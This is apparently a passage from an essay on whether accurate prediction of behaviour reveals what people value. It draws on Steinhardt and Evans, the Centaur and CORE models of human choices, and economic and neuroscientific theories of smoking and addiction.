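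What Bob says is also behaviour, so using it to infer his values requires an assumption about why he says it. Suppose he announces every New Year that he wishes he had never started smoking. He might mean it, but he might also value smoking and say this to please his wife. Taking him at his word means assuming he is sincere, which is usually reasonable. But that assumption doesn't improve the score of a model judged only on its forecasts, because the model only has to predict that Bob will say the same thing next January.

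### Knowing a friend's values without predicting her choices

Accurate prediction isn't necessary for knowing what someone values, either. Suppose a woman has known her friend Ines for thirty years and knows that Ines cares more about her daughter's happiness than about her own career or comfort. Ines is now choosing between two schools for her daughter. The woman can predict the choice no better than chance, because it depends on what Ines heard at the open days, but it would be strange to say that she doesn't know what Ines values.

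Choices depend on beliefs and memory as well as values, so someone who knows a person's values may still fail to predict their choices. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who knew how much this person wanted a drink there, but assumed the person knew the opening hours, would have predicted that they would stay at home. Another of their characters keeps forgetting her passwords. Her colleagues know that she wants to log in, but they can't tell which password she will forget next. Steinhardt and Evans use these cases to show that an algorithm that ignores false beliefs and forgetfulness might infer that the first person wanted a walk and that the second intended to keep resetting her password.

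Some choices are unpredictable because of what the person values. If Ines likes two restaurants equally and chooses on a whim, someone who knows this can only give each a 50% chance. A waiter who has noticed that she tends to come in when it rains would predict her choice better, even without knowing whether she likes the food.

Knowledge of someone's values must support some predictions, or we couldn't tell it from a guess. Ines's friend can make conditional predictions. For example, she is confident that if Ines found out about serious bullying at one school, Ines would choose the other. But the friend can know Ines's values without accurately forecasting the choices Ines actually makes, so a poor prediction score is not enough to refute an account of someone's values.

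Some suggestive evidence comes from language models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that the stage of training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes models match human behaviour less closely, across model families, sizes and training objectives. This stage often includes rewarding outputs that people prefer, so a model can get better at producing what people like while getting worse at predicting what they would do. The evidence is only suggestive because people may prefer an output that does not further anything they value.

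### Ninety-nine boring days

Steinhardt and Evans show that a false theory about someone's values can predict their behavior better than one that is nearly right. They imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. If the person is a student revising for an exam, a theory that the student simply enjoys boring tasks predicts revision every day and is right on 99 days out of 100.

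A model that understood the goal perfectly would be right every time. But it would have to work out how the revision leads to the exam and when the student can afford a rest, which gives it more ways to go wrong. Suppose it wrongly predicts a day off on two of the 99 days. It still gets day 100 right, but it is now right only 98% of the time. Switching to the log score doesn't help if each model is as confident as its record justifies:

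| | Days predicted correctly | Log score | Forecast if a short cut appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment model | 99 of 100 | −0.056 | The student keeps revising |
| Goal model with two errors | 98 of 100 | −0.098 | The student takes the short cut |

The last column shows why the better score is misleading. Suppose on day 40 the university offers to award the qualification for coursework the student has already finished. The goal model predicts the student will accept and stop revising. The enjoyment model predicts more revision, because it assigns the reward to revising itself. The offer separates revising from getting closer to the qualification, which until then had always gone together, like the smoker's evening walk and the cigarettes.

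Even someone who cares only about forecasts therefore has a reason to get the student's values right. A new situation exposes a mistake about the student's values but not one about Bob's, because Bob keeps smoking in one new situation after another.

The available data can make the student's goal even harder to detect. Steinhardt and Evans point out that we usually have short snapshots of many people rather than long histories of one person. If we took 10,000 snapshots of different students at random points in their 100 days, only about 100 would show the exam, and none would connect it to a particular student's revision. Some online services follow the same person for years, but they mostly record what happens online. Their logs might include every page of course notes the student opened, but not the exam or the internship it led to.

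Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour contains more detail than this, and that the detail would favour the correct model. Suppose the student's textbook has ten chapters and the exam covers five. The goal model divides its forecast evenly among those five, and the enjoyment model among all ten. On every study day, the goal model gives twice as much probability to the chapter the student opens. Its log-likelihood therefore gains ln 2, or about 0.69, per day on the enjoyment model's, and 69 in total. Without the chapters, the goal model was behind by 4.2, so it now leads by about 65.

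However, after a week or two, the enjoyment model could forecast nearly as well as the goal model without learning about the exam. It could predict that the student will stick to the same five chapters, but it would still be wrong about why the student reads them.

Steinhardt and Evans mention a real example of this. Linguists describe sentences as trees, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. Researchers built language models around this structure and expected them to predict text better than models that treated a sentence as a string of words. But the simpler models predicted text more accurately, because the tree structure helped only in uncommon cases.

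Later language models complicate this example. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, report that researchers now generally accept that language models represent parts of speech and grammatical relations, and that these representations affect what the models produce. The models learned these representations by predicting text, so training a model to predict well can eventually lead it to the underlying structure, but it doesn't always. Serre and Pavlick also describe models trained only on orbits simulated with Newton's laws. These models predicted the orbits very accurately but failed on related physics tasks, even though the laws are simple.

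Grammar also affects almost every sentence, so a model gets constant practice at it, while the student's goal makes a clear difference on day 100 and when a short cut appears. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that researchers could identify the predictions most closely tied to a person's values and concentrate on those. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) gives psychologists similar advice, because a model can fit the data well overall and still fail on the one comparison that an experiment was meant to test. This is sensible, but someone who doesn't yet suspect that the student is working towards an exam won't know to watch day 100.

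### Centaur, a model of 160 experiments

Psychologists now have models that predict people's choices in a wide range of experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called Centaur. It is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, trained further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in ordinary language, with 10,681,650 choices from 60,092 participants. In one experiment, participants see a series of trees, decide whether to plant each one in a particular garden, and find out how many points they have earned. The extra training rewarded Centaur only for predicting the participants' responses, not the rest of the text.

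Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. Centaur's average log score on these participants' choices was −0.44, compared with −0.58 for Llama without the extra training and −0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. This means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the participant did, while the specialised models gave about 57%. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the comparison was possible.

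Centaur also did well on some experiments that differed from its training data. Psych-101 includes a game in which people choose spaceships to search for treasure on other planets. When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a version with magic carpets, it scored −0.51 and the specialised model scored −0.61. On a gambling task with three options, where the closest training examples had two, Centaur scored −0.42 and the specialised model −0.98. Binz and colleagues had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data, and on those problems Centaur scored −1.65 and the original Llama −1.92.

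Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could outperform specialised models even without the task description. They attribute much of its advantage to patterns in the sequence of a participant's choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, although a model that followed the new instruction would have answered J throughout. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the choices, Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on two of the four tasks. It did better with the full text, so it was making some use of the rest.

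*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example much like the student one. A participant repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds, the odds swap without warning. A model that predicts the participant will repeat their last choice is right on most rounds, since people seldom switch. But when the same model plays the game itself, it tends to stay with its original option after the swap. Like the enjoyment model, it predicts well most of the time without accounting for what the participant is trying to achieve.

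Centaur had a milder version of this problem. Namazova and colleagues used a simple learning program to simulate players, and Centaur predicted the simulated choices better than the original Llama. When it played the game itself, it adapted less well than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. The evidence on other games conflicts. Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur in a task that measures how much people explore unfamiliar options, and found that it explored in a similar way to people and earned about as much (54.1 points on average against 52.8). Namazova and colleagues found that in the same task Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more rounds left to use what it learned.

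The claim that these models rely only on past choices now looks too strong. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on Psych-101 and then removed different kinds of information from the text of 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When Oh and Gobet replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than chance, and they did worse still with only the history of choices. So on average the predictions depended on what participants had seen and been told, although the test used smaller models trained in the same way, not Centaur itself.

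Even so, Oh and Gobet say that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". They recommend using the models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all, so that psychologists can see how far their theories fall short of that limit. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They reason that the same method could learn almost any regular pattern, including ones that no serious theory of the mind allows, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones.

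The dispute is about whether Centaur captures how people think, but a model could do that without revealing what they value. Two participants in the tree-planting experiment might press the same keys for different reasons. One wants the points, while the other finds the task dull but wants to do a good job for the researcher. Centaur could assign the right probability to each of their choices without distinguishing these motives, because its training never required it to.

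### CORE, a model built from memory

It is hard to know what a model as large as Centaur has learned about people. A much smaller model shows the point more clearly. In October 2026, Binz and Schulz, two of Centaur's creators, presented CORE ("contextual retrieval and encoding") in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*. CORE has 452,608 parameters, about 150,000 times fewer than Centaur. They trained it on 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments in which people respond by pressing buttons.

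CORE reads the text of an experiment as a sequence of speech sounds. It has six layers of memory, and each layer links cues to contents. At every step, a layer compares the new input with what its memory retrieves for the current cue, and stores the difference:

error = input − what the memory retrieves for the cue

new memory = old memory × forgetting factor + learning rate × error, linked to the cue

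As a simplified example with single numbers, suppose the cue retrieves 0.6 and the input is 1, so the error is 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no forgetting, the memory changes by 0.2, and the same cue will retrieve 0.8 next time. If the cue had already retrieved 1, the memory would not have changed. CORE recomputes the cue, the learning rate and the amount of forgetting from each input, so all three depend on the context. The last layer's output then gives a probability for each button.

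Binz and Schulz tested CORE on 597,873 choices from sessions that were not in its training data. Its average log score was −0.44, compared with −0.65 for Centaur on the same choices, and it did better than Centaur in 47 of the 62 studies. Part of this gap may be due to the training data, since CORE was trained on other sessions of the same experiments, while Centaur was trained on the earlier Psych-101 collection.

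Binz and Schulz also had CORE take part in the experiments, the kind of test Namazova and colleagues had asked for. They checked 67 effects that the original studies had reported in people, and CORE reproduced 50 of them. It reproduced all 11 effects concerning exploration and 10 of the 11 concerning learning from rewards, but only 7 of the 12 concerning language and social judgement. Many of the language and social tasks rely on knowledge of the world that CORE lacks, because it was trained only on text about psychology experiments.

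None of CORE's components represents what a participant values. Binz and Schulz say that it only writes to memory and retrieves from it. By contrast, the simple learning program that Namazova and colleagues used keeps a running estimate of how rewarding each option is, adjusts the estimate after each result, and applies the softmax rule to the estimates. Its errors are differences between the reward it expected and the reward it got, whereas CORE's errors are differences between the input it received and what it retrieved from memory, whether the input describes a reward, an instruction or the participant's last choice. CORE reproduced nearly all of the effects about learning from rewards without a separate variable for reward.

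Information about what participants want might still be spread through CORE's memory. Binz and Schulz acknowledge that its computations are hard to interpret, even though its principles are not. To find that information, a researcher would need examples of participants whose values were already known, and a record of button presses doesn't provide them. CORE shows that a model can predict people well without anyone having to specify what those people value.

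CORE also struggles with planning. In the treasure game, each spaceship usually flies to one planet but sometimes ends up at the other. If a player finds treasure after one of these unusual flights, repeating what worked last time means taking the same ship again, but a player who plans will take the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet. CORE failed to reproduce this sign of planning in one of the three experiments of this type. Binz and Schulz say this makes sense because CORE has no explicit mechanism for planning. A student who drops the textbook as soon as the university offers a shortcut is making the same kind of choice as the player who changes ships.

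### Predicting what people would choose after reflection

A system might need to predict only what a person would choose after adequate reflection, a possibility Steinhardt and Evans raise themselves. This is a better reply to their argument than asking for more behaviour of every kind, because people's decisions tend to fit their values better when they think for longer, ask experts or try out the options first. On this view, predicting those choices correctly would be sufficient for learning what Bob values, even though predicting his everyday smoking is not.

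If this reply is right, overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Suppose Bob thinks carefully before only 1% of his recorded choices. A model that gets all of these wrong and everything else right is 99% accurate, just like the enjoyment model. Current datasets are also poor sources for learning about reflection. The experiments that CORE learned from typically take less than an hour. Oh and Gobet add that neither Psych-101 nor its successor follows the same person from one experiment to another. The two datasets contain no examples of someone changing their mind about a choice over several weeks.

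Better data could solve that problem, but someone would still have to decide what counts as adequate reflection. If Bob decides while in denial about the risks, he may say after a minute that he has thought about it enough. If the system's designer decides, the designer's standards could determine what Bob turns out to value. For example, Bob might quit smoking after a week of reading about lung disease, but keep smoking after a week with friends who have smoked happily into old age.

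Bob's answer can stop changing for bad reasons, so letting him think until it does is not necessarily a fairer rule. He may be tired of the subject, or he may have given up on quitting, as in Frankfurt's "weary resignation". We could let Bob choose the rule after reflecting on it, but then we would have to ask whether he had reflected for long enough. Watson found the same regress in Frankfurt's levels of desire.

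Addiction makes it especially hard to choose the conditions under which Bob should reflect. He could reflect just after a cigarette, on his third day without one, or after six months without nicotine. A designer who prefers the last option assumes that craving distorts Bob's judgement. That is plausible, but six months without smoking might also change what Bob wants, and he may not then be the best judge of how much cigarettes meant to him before.

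Whether this defeats the reply depends on how Bob's reflective choices relate to his values. If the choices are only evidence of his values, they can be wrong, and predicting them perfectly is not quite sufficient. If his values just are what he would choose after adequate reflection, then predicting that choice is sufficient by definition, but deciding what counts as "adequate" requires a normative judgment that can't be made by forecasting.

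I think the reply partly succeeds, because people don't always need to agree on a single standard. Bob would presumably want to know whether the treatment works before refusing it, so a standard that includes this information is hardly an imposition on him. Suppose he, his doctor and the designer each propose a way for him to reflect, and he would choose to quit under all three. They can then conclude that he values quitting without settling whose proposal is best, and they could have learned this from an accurate forecast of his reflective choices. But if he would quit after six months without nicotine and keep smoking after a week of careful thought, they have to decide which choice should count, and forecasting both more accurately would not help them decide.

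## Addiction: the same choices, different explanations

Economists and neuroscientists have several theories of why people like Bob keep smoking, and these theories fit much of the same behaviour. People who have smoked a lot tend to keep smoking, they cut down somewhat when cigarette prices rise, and they often relapse after quitting. But the theories differ on what these people value. In one theory, a smoker who lights up is doing what they think best, while in another they may be acting on a craving for something they no longer enjoy.

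### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claim that even strong addictions are usually rational. They mean that the addict has stable preferences, looks ahead and follows a consistent plan. In their model, each cigarette adds to a stock of past smoking, which fades with time:

change in stock = current smoking − fading rate × stock

If 10% of the stock fades each day, someone who smokes ten cigarettes a day ends up with a stock of 100, because the ten they add each day then replace the ten that fade. A larger stock makes the smoker worse off, because it damages their health and may reduce their earnings. It also makes the next cigarette more valuable to them. A long-term smoker therefore feels worse than someone who never started, but would miss a cigarette more.

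The smoker weighs each cigarette against its *full price*, which is the shop price plus the money value of the harm it will do later. Becker and Murphy count a person as potentially addicted if smoking more now leads them to smoke more in future. This happens when a bigger stock of past smoking raises the appeal of the next cigarette by more than it raises the full price.

If the effect is strong enough, there is a threshold above which smoking keeps growing and below which it falls to zero. A short period of stress can push someone above it. Becker and Murphy give the example of a soldier who takes up heroin or drink while fighting in Vietnam and stays addicted after the stress has ended, although he would have abstained if he had never gone.

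On this theory, the smoker has taken the later harm into account and still values each cigarette more than anything they could have instead. Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because of a misfortune, such as a divorce or a death, and would be "even more unhappy" without the drug. An assistant that accepted this theory would have no reason to discourage a well-informed smoker.

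The theory is less demanding than the word "rational" suggests. It allows people to care very little about the future, and Becker and Murphy themselves ask whether someone who largely ignores the consequences of their actions deserves to be called rational. But it requires people to look ahead, which can be tested. If a smoker who looks ahead learns that cigarettes will cost more next year, they will expect to smoke less then. That gives them less reason to build up a taste for smoking now, so they should cut down before the price rises. A smoker who never thought ahead would not cut down until the price had risen.

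Early studies tested whether people smoked less in the year before a price rise, and generally found that they did. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, point out that smokers could seldom have known about the rises so early. Of 160 increases in US state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996, states enacted only eight at least a year ahead. Gruber and Köszegi looked instead at the months after a state enacted a tax increase and before it took effect. They used US birth records, which include how much each mother smoked and cover an average of about 5,300 births per state per month. The mothers cut down during those months. These women were therefore looking ahead, though new mothers are not typical smokers.

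### Quitting tomorrow

People can look ahead and still fail to do what they planned. *Time inconsistency* means planning one thing for later and predictably choosing another when the moment comes. Gruber and Köszegi built it into Becker and Murphy's model by changing how the smoker weighs the future:

score = U₀ + b × (γU₁ + γ²U₂ + γ³U₃ + …)

U₀ is what the person gets now, and U₁, U₂ and U₃ are what they get one, two and three days from now. The number γ is an ordinary discount factor, applied once for each day of delay. The number b is an extra weight on everything the person gets later. Economists usually write it as β, but it is unrelated to the β in the softmax rule. When b equals one, the person is consistent. When b is smaller, they are a *quasi-hyperbolic* discounter, who treats the gap between today and tomorrow as more important than the gap between any later day and the next.

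Suppose a cigarette brings 4 units of pleasure now and 6 units of harm a day later. For simplicity, let γ = 1 and b = ½. Today's cigarette scores 4 − ½ × 6 = 1, so the person smokes it. Tomorrow's cigarette scores ½ × (4 − 6) = −1, because both its pleasure and its harm are in the future, so they plan to abstain. But when tomorrow comes, that day's cigarette scores 1, and they smoke again. This can go on for years, with the person intending every evening to stop. Every 30 cigarettes bring 120 units of pleasure and 180 units of harm.

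An observer who sees only the smoking, and assumes that people discount consistently, can explain it in at least two other ways:

| Smoker | Today's cigarette | Tomorrow's cigarette, scored today | Plan for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent: harm of 6, b = ½ | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | Abstain |
| Consistent: harm of 3, no discounting | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Smoke |
| Consistent: harm of 6, weight halves every day | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | Smoke |

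All three smoke every day. If the observer assumes no discounting, they will conclude that the harm matters less than 4 units to the smoker, when it matters 6. If they assume steep but consistent discounting, they can infer the 6 units correctly, but they will think the smoker gives less than 1% weight to anything a week away. Either way, they will underestimate how much the smoker cares about the harm.

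A choice made in advance could reveal how the smokers' plans differ. Suppose a friend offers to lock up tomorrow's cigarettes tonight. The inconsistent smoker values the offer at one unit today and would give up something small to accept it. The two consistent smokers would refuse, because they want to smoke tomorrow. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish a *self-control device* of this kind, which makes smoking less attractive or harder, from a *quitting aid*, which makes not smoking less unpleasant. A consistent person might well use nicotine patches, but they would not normally pay to make smoking worse.

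Some inconsistent people would refuse the friend's offer too. Gruber and Köszegi call people *sophisticated* if they foresee changing their minds and *naive* if they don't. A naive smoker expects to abstain tomorrow anyway, so he sees no need to have the cigarettes locked up. Accepting the offer is still evidence of inconsistency, but refusing it is only weak evidence of consistency.

Ordinary price data don't help much in choosing between this theory and Becker and Murphy's, because both imply that smokers cut down before an announced tax rise. In principle, economists could estimate b and γ by comparing how smokers respond to price rises one month ahead and several months ahead. But Gruber and Köszegi's estimate of the overall response was only 2.3 times its standard error, so they couldn't usefully divide it by month. Piccoli and Tiezzi note that the equation economists usually fit to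 smoking data can't separate short-run from long-run discounting at all.

Even an observer who knew b exactly would have to decide which of the smoker's evaluations to respect. The smoker thinks the cigarette is worth having while smoking it, but not when considering it from a distance. Gruber and Köszegi side with the distant view. They call the harm that smokers do to themselves an "internality" and put it at about $30 a pack, roughly 100 times the estimated harm to other people. They calculate that even modest inconsistency would justify a tax at least a dollar a pack higher than the rational theory does. Most smokers who want to quit would probably agree with them, but favoring the distant view is a normative assumption. Someone who thinks people worry too much about the future could look at the same numbers and side with the smoker enjoying the cigarette.

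### Quitting, deposits and taxes

Smokers' actions often differ from their plans. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that in 2022, 67.7% of adult smokers wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried in the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) reports a similar pattern among American smokers in 2000, when 70% wanted to quit completely, 41% stopped for at least a day in an attempt to do so, and 4.7% lasted more than three months.

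People can want to quit without planning to, and Gruber and Köszegi found clearer evidence about plans among teenagers. Of American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of the ones who expected to stop were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of the ones who expected to continue.

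A defender of rational addiction can explain some of this. A smoker may not know how hard quitting will be, and trying can be worthwhile even if it usually fails. Suppose a successful attempt gains 50 units and a failed one loses 2 units. With an 8.8% chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.088 × 50 − 0.912 × 2, or about 2.6 units, so the smoker should try. Gruber and Köszegi accept that learning and uncertainty could play a part. But they cite an estimate that the average American smoker in the early 1990s tried to quit once every eight and a half months, and find it implausible that people learn so slowly.

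Self-control devices are harder for the rational theory to explain. Smokers have long made bets with friends or told everyone they know that they are quitting, so that being seen with a cigarette would be embarrassing. In one experiment that Gruber and Köszegi describe, people tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit and gradually lowered the limit.

Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a device like this in a randomised trial in the Philippines, reported in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). They offered smokers a savings account where they could deposit money for six months. Anyone who then passed a urine test for nicotine got the money back, and anyone who failed lost it to charity. Of the smokers offered the account, 11% accepted. Those offered it, including those who declined, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than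 a control group. The difference remained in a surprise test at 12 months, when money was no longer at stake.

The trial shows that some smokers will put their own money at risk to make smoking costlier. It provides much less evidence about the 89% who declined. They may have been content to smoke, short of cash, or naively confident that they could quit without help.

Taxes test the two theories in a different way, because the theories disagree about whether taxes make smokers better off. Leaving aside what the government does with the money, a tax can only hurt a rational addict but can help an inconsistent one. In the example above, a tax of slightly more than 1 unit on each cigarette would stop the smoker, who would then avoid a loss of 2 units per cigarette. In *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (2005), Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan compared cigarette taxes with survey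 answers about happiness in the United States and Canada. In both countries, people whose characteristics made them likely to smoke reported being happier when taxes were higher.

This evidence is valuable because it doesn't come from cigarette purchases. It favours the time-inconsistent theory, but it depends on taking reported happiness as a guide to how well people's lives are going. A smoker could be happier after quitting and still think they gave up something worthwhile.

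### Mistakes triggered by cues

In the time-inconsistent theory, the smoker always picks the option with the highest score, although the scores change with time. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, argue that addicts often take a drug by mistake, meaning that they do something other than what they prefer. In their model, a person in the "cold" mode chooses the option they most prefer, but in the "hot" mode they take the drug whatever their preferences. Past use makes the hot mode more likely, and so do cues the person associates with the drug, such as the pub where they used to smoke.

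Bernheim and Rangel base this on research into how the brain learns what to expect. They describe a simple, fast mechanism that links situations and actions to the pleasure that soon follows. Slower reasoning can overrule it. Addictive drugs act on the mechanism directly, so it comes to forecast far more pleasure than the drug delivers. The forecast produces a powerful urge that reasoning can't always overrule. In Bernheim and Rangel's view, the person has one set of preferences, and part of the brain's system for pursuing them is faulty. They deny that two selves with different preferences are fighting for control.

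They also stress that addicts sometimes take drugs rationally. A person in the cold mode may decide that a cigarette is worth it. This makes a record of smoking hard to interpret. Call the share of occasions in the hot mode h, and the share of cold occasions on which the person chooses to smoke q. Then

P(smoke) = h + (1 − h) × q

Three very different people can smoke on nine occasions in ten:

| Occasions in the hot mode | Smokes when in the cold mode | Overall rate |
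|---|---|---|
| None | 90% of the time | 90% |
| Half | 80% of the time | 90% |
| Nine in ten | Never | 90% |

Only the last of these people never chooses to smoke when the mechanism is working properly. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know which mode the person was in when making each choice.

One way to find out is to change the cues. If someone smokes at the pub but almost never on holiday, the pub may be triggering mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel point to American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War. They relapsed much less often after going home than other young male addicts did, plausibly because few things at home reminded them of the drug. Becker and Murphy also use Vietnam as an example, but they argue that the stress of the war raised the soldiers' demand for drugs, and that most of them stopped when the stress ended. Coming home removed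 both the cues and the stress, so the soldiers' recovery fits both theories.

A cue might also make a drug more enjoyable without causing any mistake. Someone who smokes mainly at the pub may simply like a cigarette with a beer. So Bernheim and Rangel rely heavily on what addicts say. Many describe their past use as a mistake, meaning that they would have been better off abstaining even at the time. Some say so while they are taking the drug. Bernheim and Rangel quote an account of a man who rushed out of his house to find heroin, knowing it would be disastrous for him. It would be odd for a rational addict to talk like this. A time-inconsistent smoker might regret yesterday's cigarette, but would think the one in their hand was worth it. *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, a later paper in decision theory, also combines data on choices with other kinds of data in the conditions that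 fully characterise its model of cues.

The two theories of self-control also lead to different policies. Bernheim and Rangel warn that cigarette taxes can backfire, because someone in the hot mode will smoke anyway and then have less money for everything else. They would rather limit advertising and make it easier for people to commit in advance, for example by entering a clinic or taking disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink alcohol.

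### Wanting without liking

There is more reason to call the urge to smoke a mistake if smoking gives less pleasure than the strength of the urge would lead us to expect. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since 1993 that addiction separates the urge from the pleasure. Their latest review, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), uses "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean a pull towards a reward or anything associated with it. The brain chemical dopamine produces this pull, and a person can have it without thinking that the reward is good, or even without being aware of the pull. "Liking" is the pleasure of having the reward.

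The theory combines three findings. Repeated use of a drug can make the dopamine system more reactive in vulnerable people, an effect called sensitisation. Sensitisation can last for months or years after someone stops taking the drug. And dopamine drives wanting but not liking. So a person's urge to take a drug can grow while their enjoyment of it stays the same or declines, and the urge can return long after withdrawal ends.

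Much of the evidence that dopamine isn't responsible for liking comes from rats. Like human infants, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. An observer who inferred value from choices would conclude that the rats had become indifferent to sugar. Similarly, patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, can be apathetic about rewards and still give normal pleasure ratings to chocolate and milkshakes.

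Robinson and Berridge also describe an experiment in which people chose a drug without noticing any effect. Cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too low to produce any feeling the users could report or any detectable effect on the heart and circulation. They pressed the cocaine button more, but often insisted that they had tried both equally. The softmax rule would therefore assign the cocaine a higher value than the salt water, even though the users said that both buttons were worthless.

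The users may have felt a pleasure they couldn't put into words. But if so, it was too faint for them to notice they were choosing it, so it is hard to see how it could have reflected anything they cared about.

According to an older theory, people start taking drugs because they enjoy them and continue, even without much pleasure, to escape withdrawal. If so, a smoker's tenth cigarette of the day provides relief from distress, which most people value. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for this reason, but they doubt that it is the main problem in addiction. Many people relapse months after their withdrawal symptoms have gone, and people can become addicted to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. To tell the theories apart, a researcher would have to record how people feel before and after taking a drug and see whether they still seek it when they aren't in distress.

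Neither theory settles whether an addict values their drug. Someone can want a cigarette intensely, get little pleasure from it and still approve of smoking, as Frankfurt's willing addict approves of his drug. Separating wanting from liking removes one common reason for thinking that people value what they pursue, which is the assumption that they enjoy it.

Robinson and Berridge don't claim that sensitisation explains all drug use. They report that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. These people may never have become strongly sensitised and may have taken drugs for company or pleasure.

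### Redish's learning model

Becker and Murphy assume that smoking makes further smoking more worthwhile. The neuroscientist David Redish showed that someone could act as though this were true even if the reward from the drug had not changed. His paper *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) starts from a standard theory of how animals learn from rewards. In this theory, as in the learning program that Namazova and colleagues used to simulate players, the learner estimates how much reward to expect and corrects the estimate after each result. Redish gives the example of a soda machine in a later textbook chapter, *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021). If you pay for one can and get two, you will be keener to use the machine next time, and if you get nothing, you will be less keen. If you get exactly one can, you still enjoy the drink, but you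 have nothing to learn.

In symbols, when the learner moves from situation Sₖ to situation Sₗ,

δ = γᵈ × [R(Sₗ) + V(Sₗ)] − V(Sₖ)

V(Sₖ) ← V(Sₖ) + ηδ

V(Sₖ) is the learned worth of the first situation, such as having a cigarette in your hand. R(Sₗ) is the reward on reaching the second, such as having smoked it, and V(Sₗ) is the worth of whatever the learner expects to follow. The factor γᵈ discounts both for the delay d. The error δ is the difference between what the learner got and what they expected, and the learning rate η determines how far the error moves the estimate. Many neuroscientists think bursts of dopamine carry this error signal. With an ordinary reward, V(Sₖ) rises until it matches the reward, δ falls to zero and learning stops.

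Drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine directly, whatever the person expected. Redish represents this by adding a term D(Sₗ) for the drug's own surge of dopamine:

δ = max{ γᵈ × [R(Sₗ) + V(Sₗ)] − V(Sₖ) + D(Sₗ), D(Sₗ) }

"Max" means "take the larger of the two", so δ can never fall below D(Sₗ), however high the learner's expectations are. Every time the drug is taken, the brain receives a signal that it was better than expected, and the learned value of taking it keeps rising.

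Suppose an ordinary treat and a drug both give a reward of 1 every time. Let the drug's surge be 0.025, as in one of Redish's simulations, and let the learning rate be 0.2, with no delay and nothing further to expect afterwards. Starting from zero, the learned worth of each is:

| Times taken | Ordinary treat | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 5.92 |

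After ten uses, the learner values the drug and the treat almost equally. After a thousand, it will work nearly six times as hard for the drug, although the drug has never been more rewarding than the treat. Redish doubts that learned worth grows without limit, because the body adapts. He ran another version in which each dose weakened the effect of dopamine by 1%. The drug's worth then stayed finite, and the simulated addicts behaved in much the same way.

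Becker and Murphy's theory can also explain why people choose a drug more often the more they have taken it. In their theory, past use makes the next dose a better choice for the person, whereas in Redish's model it raises only the estimate that guides the choice. An observer who infers value from choices therefore recovers the estimate V rather than the reward R. R isn't necessarily what the person values on reflection, but the model shows how people can pursue something out of proportion even to the reward they get from it.

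Redish suggested that prices could help separate the theories. If the learned worth of a drug keeps growing, a fixed price matters less and less, so addicts should become less sensitive to price the longer they use the drug. He thinks the rational theory implies that demand for drugs and demand for ordinary goods respond to price in similar ways. But insensitivity to price doesn't by itself show that someone is making a mistake. In the later chapter, Redish points out that people will pay almost anything for oxygen, and that the poet Osip Mandelstam went on writing after Stalin sent him to the gulag. A model that treated everything people pursue persistently and at great sacrifice as a malfunction would misclassify the things they care about most.

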